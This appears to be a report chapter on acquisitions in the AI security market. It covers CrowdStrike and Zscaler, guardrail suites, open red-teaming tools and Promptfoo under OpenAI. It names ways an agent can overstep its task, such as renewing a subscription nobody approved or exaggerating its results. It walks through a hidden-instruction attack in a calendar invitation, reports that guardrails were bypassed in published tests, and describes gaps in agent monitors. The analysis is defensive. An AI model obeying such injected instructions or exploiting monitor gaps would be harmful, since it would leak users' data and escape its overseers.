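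CrowdStrike's existing shareholders would own 84.1% of the combined company and Zscaler's 15.9%, according to Morningstar's *CrowdStrike to Buy Zscaler in $43.9 Billion Stock Swap* (2026). CrowdStrike would issue new shares equal to about 19% of its existing shares, just below the 20% at which Nasdaq's rules would normally require its shareholders to approve the deal. The companies can lower the exchange ratio to stay below that limit, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler in all-stock deal* (2026), which summarises CrowdStrike's regulatory filing.

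Zscaler's shareholders must approve the deal, and holders of about 34% of its shares have agreed to support it. If Zscaler accepts a better offer, it will owe CrowdStrike $1.4 billion. The deal also needs clearance from competition authorities and governments that review foreign investments.

The companies expect to close the deal between 1 August 2027 and 31 January 2028. Their agreement sets a deadline of 23 November 2027, which they can extend by three months. They will remain separate companies until the deal closes, so any claims about its effects on products, prices or research are still predictions.

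### What one owner would hold

After the deal, CrowdStrike would own four of the 25 startups in the yearly tables, along with four other companies that it or Zscaler has bought or agreed to buy:

| Current or prospective owner | Company | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | Filters prompts |
| CrowdStrike | SGNL | Controls access for people and AI systems |
| CrowdStrike | Seraphic | Secures web browsers |
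| CrowdStrike | Fiddler (announced) | Records, tests and filters agents' behaviour |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode (announced) | Tests AI systems by attacking them |
| Zscaler | SPLX | Tests AI systems by attacking them |
| Zscaler | SquareX | Secures web browsers |
| Zscaler | Symmetry Systems (announced) | Maps who and what can reach a company's data |

Symmetry is in the table because Zscaler (2026) announced plans to buy the company and use its technology to govern communication between agents.

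Several of these products overlap. Dreadnode and SPLX both do red teaming, and Seraphic and SquareX both secure browsers. Even without Zscaler, CrowdStrike would have two prompt filters, because Fiddler's software, much like Pangea's, blocks malicious prompts and harmful output. CrowdStrike therefore has more reason to close a product than when it bought Pangea, even if only to avoid maintaining two similar ones.

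If CrowdStrike merges the red-teaming teams and keeps both sets of attack methods, every customer gets a better test than either startup offered, provided Dreadnode's methods find weaknesses that SPLX's miss. If it keeps only the more popular set, some weaknesses may go unnoticed.

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, gave a practical argument for combining CrowdStrike and Zscaler. If an agent sends confidential data from a customer's laptop to an AI model that the customer hasn't approved, CrowdStrike's software can detect the agent's activity on the laptop, while Zscaler's can follow the data across the network. The companies already have 16 integrations and more than 2,000 shared customers, so some customers can use the products together today. But Kurtz argued that "one company integrates everything", including the product roadmap, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To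 Know On CrowdStrike's 'Watershed' Zscaler Acquisition Deal*.

A joint roadmap can speed up work that needs both products, but two sets of managers no longer decide separately which problems deserve attention. CrowdStrike may now build a feature that Zscaler rejects, and customers can compare the results, but after the merger one rejection could end the project at both companies.

CrowdStrike would also train its security models on data from both devices and networks. Zscaler processes more than 750 billion transactions a day, so the combined data could help reveal an attack that looks harmless in either kind of data alone. In Bouwman and colleagues' study of threat data, the two leading vendors they examined had few findings in common, which suggests that such combinations are worthwhile.

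The outage of July 2024 is a reason for caution. Zscaler protects half of the Fortune 500, and CrowdStrike said in 2024 that it worked with 298 of them. If both figures still hold, at least 48 Fortune 500 companies use both vendors, and probably far more do. The two vendors' systems are currently separate, so a mistake at one need not affect the other. Kurtz wants a single kill switch that would stop an agent on its device and cut its network connection. It would help in an emergency, but a wrong command could disable important software in both places at once.

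Regulators may find few products that compete directly, because CrowdStrike mainly protects devices and Zscaler protects connections. The deal may even increase competition with Palo Alto Networks, which sells both kinds of protection. It is harder to tell whether CrowdStrike would give its own device software better access to Zscaler than it gives competitors' products, as rivals feared Intel would favour McAfee. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, said other companies would still be able to build tools that work with its platform (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*). This assurance is weaker than the terms Intel's competitors got in 2011, when they received equal technical information for five years and could go to arbitration if Intel withheld it.

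### Is the market closing?

Judging by these purchases, a few large vendors may soon control AI security, especially as some startups change hands twice. Zscaler bought SPLX in 2025, and SPLX may go to CrowdStrike in 2027. Proofpoint bought Acuvity in February 2026 and has agreed to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion, which would also give it AllTrue.ai.

So far, however, ownership is fairly spread out. Seventeen companies bought the 25 startups in the two yearly tables. If the Zscaler and Varonis deals go through, 15 owners will remain. CrowdStrike will then own four of these startups, the most of any company, followed by Cisco and F5 with three each. In the Agent Security Index, 74 of the 102 tools still had no parent company in November 2026.

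The pace of buying across all of cybersecurity has not risen much either. SecurityWeek counted more than 420 acquisitions in 2025, or about 35 a month. It counted 42 in February 2026 and 37 in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*). Most of those deals do not involve AI security, so we can conclude only that AI security startups were bought in an already busy market.

Investors are also still funding startups. AIR Security, which checks agents' plugins and tool servers, announced $50 million in funding in 2026, and HiddenLayer raised $100 million that September. With 100 employees costing $250,000 each a year, a company could run for two years on $50 million without any sales. That is enough time to build a product and win some customers, but investors will eventually want a return.

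New funding doesn't always keep a startup independent for long. Zenity agreed to sell less than four months after investors valued it at $500 million in August 2026. Globes estimates that its two founders will each receive about $100 million in cash, plus shares. Vertex, an early investor, will get back 20 to 30 times its initial investment. Such payouts give other founders a strong reason to enter the market, as the economists' models of entry for buyout predict.

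Buyers now include AI developers as well as security and networking vendors. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere were among the companies behind October 2026's significant cybersecurity deals, according to Kovacs. Having more potential buyers may strengthen startups' bargaining position, but it also makes it harder to find a tester with no ties to the developer of the model being tested.

Counting companies can make the market look more open than it is, because most startups are tiny compared with the incumbents. CrowdStrike and Zscaler together expect more than $10 billion a year in recurring revenue, at least 250 times Zenity's implied annual sales. Most of that revenue comes from older products, so it doesn't measure their share of AI security.

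Nobody appears to publish reliable figures on how AI security sales are divided between suites and independent companies. Bundling makes them hard to produce. If a customer pays $1 million for a suite that includes a guardrail at no extra charge, the vendor could report anything from none to a large part of that sum as AI security revenue. The startup that lost the sale may know only that the customer got a guardrail from another company.

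## 2025 and 2026: AI safety features inside the suites, and how they connect

In autumn 2026, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike each reported that an AI security product had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions. Because of bundling, these figures are only a rough guide to demand, but they suggest that large customers pay extra for at least some AI security, even when they buy it as part of a suite.

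### What four suites contain

| Product | Main parts that came from purchases | How customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS | Protect AI, Portkey, Koi, CyberArk, Chronosphere | Separate product, often within a larger contract |
| CrowdStrike's Falcon AIDR and Falcon Guardian | Pangea, with Fiddler and Dreadnode to follow | Modules added to a Falcon contract |
| Cisco AI Defense | Robust Intelligence | Subscription |
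| Microsoft's Agent 365 and Defender | Adallom, for monitoring cloud services | Agent 365 costs $15 per user a month, or comes with the Microsoft 365 E7 suite |

Prisma AIRS began as protection for chatbots and other AI applications, using Protect AI's model scanning and red teaming. Later purchases extended it to agents. According to Palo Alto Networks (2026), Koi monitors agents on staff computers, CyberArk's technology controls what agents may access, and Chronosphere stores and analyses records of what they do. Portkey supplied a gateway, a central server that passes agents' requests to AI models and can apply the same rules to every request.

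Prisma AIRS had more than 100 customers in the quarter that ended in January 2026 (Eberly, *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*) and more than 300 a quarter later (MarketBeat, *Palo Alto Networks Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Palo Alto Networks reported more than 800 by the end of July (*Q4 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). If revenue was close to $100 million, the average customer paid about $125,000 a year.

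Some customers pay far more. One payments company signed a $53 million contract in that quarter and committed a "high seven-figure" sum, less than a fifth of the total, to Prisma AIRS. Still, Prisma AIRS brought in only about 1% of the $9.1 billion in recurring revenue from the vendor's newer products. Its managers therefore have a reason to judge it partly by how well it helps sell the products that bring in the other 99%.

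CrowdStrike turned Pangea's prompt filter into Falcon AIDR, which went on sale in December 2025, three months after CrowdStrike announced it was buying Pangea. CRN's *CrowdStrike Debuts AI Detection And Response* describes AIDR as the 32nd module of the Falcon suite. AIDR shows which AI tools employees use, blocks risky prompts and can stop confidential data from reaching a model.

In September 2026 CrowdStrike added Falcon Guardian, which monitors agents on Windows and Mac computers. Pangea had protected prompts that people typed, but "agents don't type, they act", a CrowdStrike executive said in Channel Insider's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian Secures Autonomous AI Agents*. Guardian links each prompt to the tools the agent then used and the changes it made on the computer, according to CrowdStrike (2026). It can also block agents that the customer has not approved.

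Guardian uses the software that Falcon customers already run, so they have nothing new to install. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* describes a trade-off between this convenience and customers' growing dependence on one vendor for their security. It also notes that three announced parts, including a gateway, were not ready at launch and that CrowdStrike disclosed no price. CrowdStrike says a contract called Falcon Flex lets customers swap modules and get access to new ones. A customer with this contract could try Guardian without looking for another supplier.

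CrowdStrike's George Kurtz announced in November that Guardian had passed $100 million "in its first year", 24/7 Wall St. reported. Guardian was less than three months old, so he was probably counting from the launch of AIDR. He did not say how many customers it had. Its possible reach is large, since Falcon had detected more than 1,800 AI applications across nearly 160 million installations by March 2026, according to Techzine.

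Cisco sells AI Defense alongside its network equipment. In *Zero Trust for Agentic AI*, Cisco promises the same guardrails for its own agents, other companies' agent platforms and popular AI applications. There appears to be no separate public count of AI Defense customers.

Microsoft built most of its agent controls itself. Agent 365 keeps a list of a company's agents and what they may access, while Defender looks for attacks on them. Microsoft includes Agent 365 in its most expensive office suite, so customers who buy the suite for other reasons get Agent 365 without buying it separately.

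### Fiddler, Dreadnode and the kill switch

CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's software as Falcon Observe. It expects to release this and Dreadnode's testing tools by the end of January 2027, Otto reports. Alspach (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* that Dreadnode's staff will join a CrowdStrike research laboratory and that their test results will help train the company's own security models. That training could help Falcon customers who never buy the testing product. Other vendors' customers would benefit only if CrowdStrike published what it learned.

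CrowdStrike also introduced a kill switch that lets a person stop one agent or all of them. Kurtz pointed out that the switch is outside the model, so an agent cannot rewrite it or talk its way past it.

But someone has to notice the problem in time. If a faulty agent deletes 50 files a second and an employee needs two minutes to understand the alert and press the switch, the company loses 6,000 files. The switch also works only if CrowdStrike has some control over the place where the agent runs, so it cannot stop a copy on a stranger's server.

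Another new feature learns how each agent normally behaves and raises an alarm when that changes, even if the agent has broken no rule. It would flag an agent that suddenly reads thousands of personnel files, but it would miss one that has exaggerated its results since its first day, because it would have learned to treat the exaggeration as normal. Fiddler's checks for made-up answers might catch that agent, which is a good reason to combine the two.

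### One calendar invitation, step by step

F5's calendar invitation example shows where each part of such a suite could act. Suppose the agent manages appointments, and the invitation's hidden instruction tells it to send a file of passwords to an outsider. F5 would supply the traffic filter, and Zenity would supply the record of the agent's purpose.

| Step | What the traffic filter receives | What the record of purpose adds | Where a block could occur |
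|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the invitation | The text, including the hidden instruction | The agent should only be arranging meetings | In the traffic, before the instruction reaches the model |
| The agent opens a file of passwords | A valid request from an agent with permission | Arranging meetings does not require passwords | On the agent's platform, or in the traffic |
| The agent sends the file to an outsider | A permitted connection with data in it | The agent has no reason to send files there | In the traffic |

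It is best to block the hidden instruction at the first step. Otto reports that the combined products should remove it and let the agent read the rest of the invitation and continue its work. If the filter misses the instruction, only the record of purpose can show that the second step is wrong.

The two products would also improve each other. F5 plans to use its traffic data to train Zenity's models of normal behaviour, and F5's filters would use Zenity's records to predict what each agent will do. F5 does not yet own Zenity, so these are still plans.

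Some actions never reach F5's filter. If the agent runs on a laptop and the password file is stored there too, opening the file creates no network traffic to inspect. Falcon Guardian or Zenity's software for staff computers might catch it.

A record of an agent's purpose also has to be precise, which is difficult. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays approved invoices and finds a subscription due for renewal. The agent can use the payment system and the amount is within its limit, so it may treat the renewal as part of its job. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. OpenAI recommends giving the agent authority only for its specific task and requiring separate approval for anything new. If the company has recorded the agent's purpose only as "pay the bills", a monitor cannot determine whether the renewal is a mistake.

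### How well guardrails did in tests

CrowdStrike claims that its filter detects 99% of attacks on prompts, according to NAND Research, which thinks the product's success depends partly on whether independent teams can confirm such claims. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Suppose a company's employees and agents send a million prompts a day, and 100 of them are attacks. A filter with 99% detection catches 99 of the attacks. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts, it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, and staff would soon stop reading them.

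*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a June 2025 study by Palo Alto Networks' research team, tested the filters that three large cloud providers build into their AI services. Two of the filters blocked about nine in ten harmful prompts, and the third blocked only about half. One of the two stronger filters also blocked about 13% of harmless prompts, while the other two filters each blocked less than 1%. Products that a customer might assume were equivalent therefore performed very differently. The ranking needs confirmation because Palo Alto Networks sells a competing filter, did not name the providers and used only 123 harmful prompts.

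Filters do much worse against attackers who study them and keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including filters from Protect AI, Meta and Google. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates near zero. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters, including Microsoft's and Meta's, and some methods got past particular filters every time. Several of the researchers on this second paper worked for Mindgard, which sells AI security testing and so benefits when filters look weak.

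A persistent attacker can get past a filter even if it is as good as CrowdStrike claims. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter is still worth having because it stops careless attackers and gives staff time to notice determined ones. But a company that relies on it alone and gives its agents wide permissions is taking a large risk.

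No public test appears to compare the same guardrail before and after its maker was sold. The 2025 study tested a free version of Protect AI's filter, so the result is weak evidence about the one in Prisma AIRS. Buyers have added features, as CrowdStrike did when it extended Pangea's work to agents, but this does not prove that detection improved. NAND Research judges that specialist products are often more mature at detecting prompt injection, while Falcon has better data on what happens on the computer. That would give a careful customer a reason to use both.

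### Access to other companies' agents

A monitor can inspect network traffic, run on the computer where the agent works, or connect to the platform that operates the agent. The first two methods need less help from the platform. For example, SurePath AI, now part of F5, finds AI tools from network traffic and does not need a connection to every application, according to MSSP Alert. But traffic alone may not show which task the agent was working on.

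An outside monitor can learn an agent's task by connecting to the agent's platform, on terms that the platform's operator sets. In September 2025 Microsoft introduced such a connection for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Before an agent uses a tool, Copilot Studio can send details of the planned action to the monitor, which approves or blocks it. If the monitor does not respond within one second, the agent goes ahead.

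According to SecuritySenses, Zenity uses its access to block actions inside Copilot Studio and Microsoft Foundry, another Microsoft service for building agents. Microsoft's time limit keeps agents fast and prevents a broken monitor from stopping a customer's business. It also rules out slow, thorough checks and lets an agent act unsupervised when the monitor is overloaded. A hospital might prefer its agents to stop when that happens, but a shop might not. Zenity cannot make that choice for either customer. Microsoft also sells a competing monitor in Defender.

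NAND Research finds that Microsoft's protection works best for Microsoft's own products and is less useful for agents built elsewhere. It considers Cisco's and Palo Alto Networks' products better at inspecting networks than individual computers. This may already be out of date for Palo Alto Networks, because it bought Koi, whose software runs on staff computers and had more than 100 customers by July 2026. If so, the purchase filled a gap that Palo Alto Networks would otherwise have needed time to close.

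Startups often connect to many platforms because they have none of their own to favour. Fiddler works with agents built on Amazon's and Google's tools and on LangGraph, an open-source framework. CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to keep these connections, since Falcon customers use all of these platforms. It also lets some other firms connect to its products. According to CrowdStrike, TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, can apply Falcon AIDR's guardrails to the gateway's traffic. Gateway makers may have less reason to rely on this arrangement once CrowdStrike releases its own gateway.

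### What the open standards cover

Three open standards make it easier to connect these products, though each covers only part of the problem.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent finds and calls outside tools | A required statement of the agent's purpose, and any duty to let a monitor inspect or block a call |
| OpenTelemetry | How software records its steps, including calls to AI models and tools | Which steps a platform must record and who may read them |
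| Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) | Common names and formats for security events, such as a sign-in or a changed file | Whether a vendor shares the events, and how another product can act on them |

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. It reduces the number of connections developers have to build, much as Phantom and Demisto did for security tools. With MCP, ten agents and ten tools need 20 connections instead of up to 100. A security product that supports MCP can also use one method to inspect calls to many tools.

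MacVittie (2025), in *Context Is the New Perimeter*, written for F5, argues that MCP calls carry structured information about an agent's goals, role and rules, which security products could check. Developers can add this information, but the protocol does not require it. MacVittie also warns that the information can drift away from the real task, after which the agent is "confidently" wrong. A filter that trusted this information would approve the wrong actions.

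OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that many observability vendors support. Its rules for AI systems set common names for details such as the model used, the length of the answer and the tool called. Recording the full text of prompts and answers is optional because they can contain medical details or trade secrets. But without the text, an investigator may know that an agent called the payment system but not why.

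OCSF, which Amazon, Splunk and other companies started in 2022, addresses the more basic problem that products use different names for the same information. One may record "user" where another records "account name", so analysts have to translate before they can search both. OCSF makes it easier for a customer to move its records to a new vendor, but the customer will still have to rewrite many of its rules for detecting attacks.

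A platform can comply with all three standards and still refuse to let a competitor's monitor stop an agent, because the standards cover messages and records, not permission to act. Industry groups, including the Coalition for Secure AI, are working on further standards for agents. Zenity, a member of the coalition, expects companies to adopt the results within about 18 months, according to SecuritySenses. Vendors have the staff and practical knowledge for this work, but they also have an interest in rules that suit their own products, and few victims of rare accidents can afford to send anyone to the meetings.

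### The European review of Google and Wiz

The European Commission considered a similar conflict of interest when it reviewed Google's purchase of Wiz. Wiz's scanner also covers systems that run on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. After the purchase, Google could make Wiz work less well on those clouds or bundle Wiz with Google's own cloud on terms that rivals could not match. It might also learn sensitive information about its competitors from Wiz's data.

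Such a strategy could pay off even if it hurt Wiz. Suppose 100 customers each pay $1 million a year to Wiz and $50 million a year to Amazon. If Google made Wiz worse on Amazon's cloud and 40 customers dropped Wiz, Wiz would lose $40 million a year. But if one customer moved to Google's cloud, Google would gain $50 million a year in sales. The result depends on whether unhappy customers would replace Amazon or Wiz.

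The European Commission approved Google's purchase of Wiz without conditions on 10 February 2026. It concluded that customers could replace Wiz's scanner, and it found several credible competitors. It noted that Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud infrastructure. It also found that the data Google would obtain about rival clouds was not commercially sensitive and that other security companies could generally get it too.

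The decision was reasonable on those facts. Intel dominated the market for processors when the Commission set conditions for its purchase of McAfee, and customers could hardly switch processors just because a security product ran slowly. Google had no comparable hold over cloud customers. Still, the approval lets Google decide on commercial grounds how well Wiz supports other clouds, and customers will have to notice for themselves if that support gradually gets worse.

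The reasoning may not apply to agents. A customer unhappy with Wiz can buy another scanner that uses the same access to Amazon's cloud. But if an agent platform's operator closes its interface to outside monitors, they all lose access, and the customer must either accept the platform's own monitor or rebuild its agents elsewhere.

### One suite or several products

Vendors argue that attacks pass through the gaps between separate products, which F5's Kunal Anand calls "the seams between them, where attackers live". The calendar example supports him. But sharing information closes these gaps, and separate companies can do that too.

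Suppose a company faces 100 attacks. A single product can recognise 70 of them from its own data, and the other 30 can be detected only by combining data from the network and the computer. Two good specialist products that don't share data catch 90% of the 70, or 63 attacks. A suite has slightly weaker detectors, but its parts share data, so it catches 80% of all 100. If the specialist products also shared data and caught 80% of the other 30, their total would rise to 87.

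In this example, the suite is the better choice until the specialists connect their products. A large bank may have engineers who can build and maintain those connections, but a company with two security employees probably does not, and a suite with one console may be the only arrangement it will actually monitor. Zenity's customers are mostly very large companies, according to Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million*, so F5 could bring Zenity's technology to smaller ones.

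A suite can still leave gaps. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that combining purchased products can leave customers with a fragmented system, and says it has put its AI security controls behind a single entry point to avoid this. A shared entry point helps, but the products behind it must also exchange data quickly enough to stop an agent mid-task.

Leaving CrowdStrike becomes more expensive the longer a customer stays. Guardian sends its records directly to CrowdStrike's system for storing and searching security logs. CrowdStrike says this saves money because competing AI tools require a separate log system that gets more expensive as customers add agents. But over time, a customer will write detection rules and train staff for CrowdStrike's system. Suppose replacing it would cost $600,000 and a better product would prevent an extra $150,000 in losses each year. Switching would take four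 years to pay for itself, which is longer than many contracts last.

Palo Alto Networks says customers that adopted its suites were spending over 20% more with the company in mid-2026 than a year earlier. Some probably bought more because the products worked well together, and others because adding a module was easier than bringing in a new supplier, but the figure doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

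A customer can protect itself to some extent by insisting on a contract that lets it export its records in a standard format, preserves its connections to other vendors' products, and requires long notice before the vendor closes a product or an interface.

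## 2025 and 2026: open tools, public tests and researchers after a purchase

People who use a startup's free tools have no contract with its buyer, so they cannot negotiate a notice period, and only the licence protects them. Protect AI, Invariant Labs and Promptfoo released their main tools under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which let anyone copy, change and sell the code. Unlike Snort's licence, both also let a company build a closed product from the code.

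### What became of the free tools

The table covers the public work of four startups that larger vendors bought. Archiving a project leaves its code online but prevents further changes. A dash means there is no reliable date or no known notice.

| Tool or service | Licence | Last known release | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Notice of closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's LLM Guard | MIT | 0.3.16, May 2025 | No code changes for three months by February 2025 | Last known code change in October 2025 | Archived 9 July 2026 |
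| Protect AI's Rebuff | Apache 2.0 | 0.1.1, January 2024 | Last code change in August 2024 | None | Archived 16 May 2025 |
| Protect AI's ModelScan | Apache 2.0 | 0.8.8, early 2026 | Version 0.8.1 in September 2024 | Versions 0.8.7 and 0.8.8 | – |
| Protect AI's huntr | Service, not software | – | Paid for reports of flaws in open-source AI software | Prize contests from June 2026 | Open-source programme ended 30 June 2026 |
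| Invariant Labs' scanner, now Snyk Agent Scan | Apache 2.0 | 0.6.0, August 2026 | Released in April 2025 | 426 code changes in the year to August 2026 | Still open, but takes no outside code |
| Invariant Labs' guardrails | Apache 2.0 | – | In development | Last listed activity in January 2026 | – |
| Lakera's Gandalf game | Free website | – | Launched in 2023 | Supplied attacks for a new benchmark in October 2025 | – |
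| Lakera's PINT benchmark | MIT, with most test prompts private | – | Published in 2024 | – | – |
| SPLX's Agentic Radar | Apache 2.0 | – | Released in 2025 | – | – |

Protect AI had let work on two of its tools slow down before Palo Alto Networks owned them. RepositoryStats' *protectai / llm-guard* shows a three-month gap in work on LLM Guard. Rebuff, a filter for prompt injection, had gone eight months without a change when the companies announced the sale, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Protect AI had bought Rebuff from its original developers in 2023, as Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* reported. AppSec Santa dates Rebuff's archiving to May 2025, after the announcement but before the sale closed. The sale may still have contributed to the slowdown, since a startup that expects a buyer has less reason to spend money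 on free tools.

Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, continued developing Invariant's scanner, which looks for hidden commands in the tool servers and instruction files that agents use. Ecosyste.ms counted 595 code changes by late August 2026, or about 36 a month in both the scanner's first five months and the year that followed. But Snyk's *Agent Scan* states that the project accepts no outside code, only bug reports and suggestions.

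According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan*, the first version relied on the company's online service to recognise malicious instructions, so anyone who copied the openly licensed code would still have needed that service. In May 2026, the software directory Meshkore listed Invariant's separate guardrails project as having had no activity since January. The technology may continue in Snyk's paid products, since Snyk Labs had said it would use the guardrails to protect customers' agents in real time.

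In Lakera's Gandalf game, players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. In a later version, they attack agents. In October 2025, the month after Check Point announced it was buying Lakera, the startup's researchers and the UK AI Security Institute used attacks from that version in b3, a public benchmark of the models inside agents. Lakera's earlier benchmark, PINT, tests prompt filters. Lakera keeps most of PINT's prompts private so that vendors can't train their filters on them, but this means outsiders have to trust Lakera, whose own filter led the published ranking.

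SPLX's Agentic Radar reads an agent's code and maps the tools it can use. Zscaler, like Cisco with Snort, could close only later versions.

### Why counting code changes misleads

Whether code changes continue after a purchase can be a misleading way to judge its effect on an open tool. Protect AI's *ModelScan*, for example, describes a tool that reads a model file byte by byte and looks for signs of unsafe code without running the file. File formats change slowly, so a scanner that already handles the main ones may need only a few updates a year.

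*LLM Guard Is Archived*, a blog post from the competing vendor Grepture, points out that the LLM Guard filter looks for passwords and access keys by their format, so it will miss any new format that appears after its last update.

Suppose a prompt filter blocks 80 of 100 new attacks at release but only 55 of 100 a year later, while a file scanner catches 95 of 100 both times. If neither tool changed during that year, their update histories look the same, but only the filter has become less effective. A fair comparison would test each version on attacks collected after its release.

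Frequent code changes can also mislead, because they may only fix spelling or update third-party code. AI coding tools now make changes too, and one is listed among the contributors to Snyk's scanner. Projects that nobody has bought also slow down when volunteers change jobs or lose interest. A handful of tools is too few to separate the effect of a purchase from these other causes.

### From bug bounty to prize contest

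Protect AI bought huntr in 2023 and turned it into a bug bounty for open-source AI software. Palo Alto Networks acquired huntr when it bought Protect AI. The programme stopped taking reports on 30 June 2026 and closed a month later.

Huntr told researchers it would not process or pay for reports still waiting at that point, and would keep them private. It advised the software's maintainers to move to other services, such as GitHub's free system for reporting flaws. A separate programme for flaws in model file formats stayed open.

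The new huntr runs contests in which researchers attack a simulated agent, such as a stockbroker's assistant or a medical triage bot, and try to make it do something forbidden. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* argues that this spares researchers long reports and months of waiting, because software detects a successful attack at once. It also says that checking reports had been a heavy burden for maintainers. That complaint was common elsewhere. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program that no company had bought, ended their own bug bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of poor reports.

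Still, the change moved effort from other people's software to a problem that Palo Alto Networks sells a product for. A report about a flaw in a free library can protect everyone who uses it. A successful attack in a contest teaches the organiser how people get past guardrails, and huntr says its work will strengthen the defences in Prisma AIRS. The maintainers of a small library can still receive reports through GitHub, but GitHub's system doesn't pay the researchers who look for flaws.

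### Promptfoo under OpenAI

Ian Webster, who led a team building AI products at the chat company Discord, started Promptfoo in his spare time. Developers use it to run the same questions through several models and compare the answers, or to attack their own applications before release.

Promptfoo attacks an application by having AI models pose as users and talk to it. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* explains that when an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses the result to design a deeper test. Promptfoo tests for prompt injection and leaked data, but also for ordinary misbehaviour, such as a shop's chatbot promising a refund it has no authority to give or a homework tutor offering political opinions. Some of this testing is close to AI safety work, because the misbehaviour can happen without an attacker.

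By July 2025 more than 125,000 developers had used Promptfoo's free tool, and over 30 Fortune 500 companies were running the paid version. When OpenAI announced the purchase on 9 March 2026, it said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, or at least 125, trusted Promptfoo's tools. That figure may include companies that used only the free version. According to Promptfoo's website, its users included teams at Anthropic and Google, which compete with OpenAI.

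OpenAI (2026) promised to keep developing the free tool and said that its licence would stay the same. In a post quoted in CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*, Promptfoo's other founder, Michael D'Angelo, promised that the team would also keep accepting outside contributions and supporting models from several companies.

OpenAI appears to have kept the promises that outsiders can easily check. Ecosyste.ms recorded new code for Promptfoo on 7 June 2026, when the project's description still advertised comparisons of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Promptfoo's separate scanner for model files had a new release in May, according to PyPI, a public library of software packages. A copy of the project from August still included Promptfoo's statement that the tool was open source under the MIT licence. However, LLM Guard was archived more than a year after Protect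 AI's sale was announced, so the first five months are weak evidence about Promptfoo's long-term future.

### When the tested company owns the test

OpenAI now owns a tool that people use to decide whether its models are safer than its competitors'. It could gain from this without falsifying anything, because the choice of tests can change the result.

Suppose a test set contains 50 prompt injections and 50 attempts to extract private data. Model A fails 10 of the injection tests and 2 of the data tests, while model B fails 4 and 8, so each fails 12 in total. The test set's owner then adds 50 more data tests of the same difficulty. Model A now fails 14 of 150 and model B fails 20, so A looks clearly better even though every test is fair. An owner who sells model A might add those tests first because its customers had asked about data leaks, without intending to favour its model.

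Open code lets users see which tests exist, change the mix and run everything again, but it doesn't show them tests that nobody has added. If OpenAI's staff discover an attack that works on its models, they have a good reason to fix the models before publishing the test, since criminals could use it too. Outsiders can't know whether the staff would give a competitor as much time to fix its models. Promptfoo also creates many of its attacks on its own servers by default. Users can turn this off, but they may then get weaker attacks.

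Anyone unhappy with OpenAI's choices can copy the project and develop it separately. More than 240 people had contributed to it by the time of the purchase, so a copy could draw on people who already know the code. But a red-teaming tool constantly needs new attacks, and the full-time team works for OpenAI. An outside developer has published a copy of LLM Guard, and PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* describes that copy as actively maintained. The Grepture post expresses doubt about such copies and recommends them only to organisations with staff to maintain the code, though Grepture has a commercial interest in selling those organisations its own product instead.

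The best argument for the purchase is that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses Promptfoo finds. As an independent company, Promptfoo could tell a customer that a model obeyed hidden instructions, but it could not retrain the model. If OpenAI uses the tool to find and correct such a weakness, every user of the model is safer, including those who never test it. But OpenAI's ownership also makes Promptfoo's results less useful as evidence for a customer choosing between OpenAI and another developer.

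Cankurt suggests Garak and PyRIT as substitute tools for red teaming, but they have a similar problem. Garak belongs to NVIDIA and PyRIT to Microsoft, and both companies sell AI products. Inspect, a free testing framework, belongs to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A customer can also run two tools with different owners and investigate any disagreement, which takes more time but adds no licence fees.

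### Where the researchers went

Virtue AI's founders included Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, academics who had helped write *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 study that showed how to make OpenAI's GPT models produce toxic text and leak private data. In June 2026 Meta hired all three and some of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Two months later Fortinet bought the company, including its product. Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised Virtue AI, confirms both deals.

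Axios reports that Li and Song would answer to an executive of Meta's AI division, while Koyejo would answer to the head of its fundamental research laboratory, which may make it easier for Koyejo to publish. Papers published in the months after the move would mostly describe earlier work, so they can't show how much freedom Meta allows. A better test will be whether the three publish serious flaws in Meta's own models, as they did for OpenAI's.

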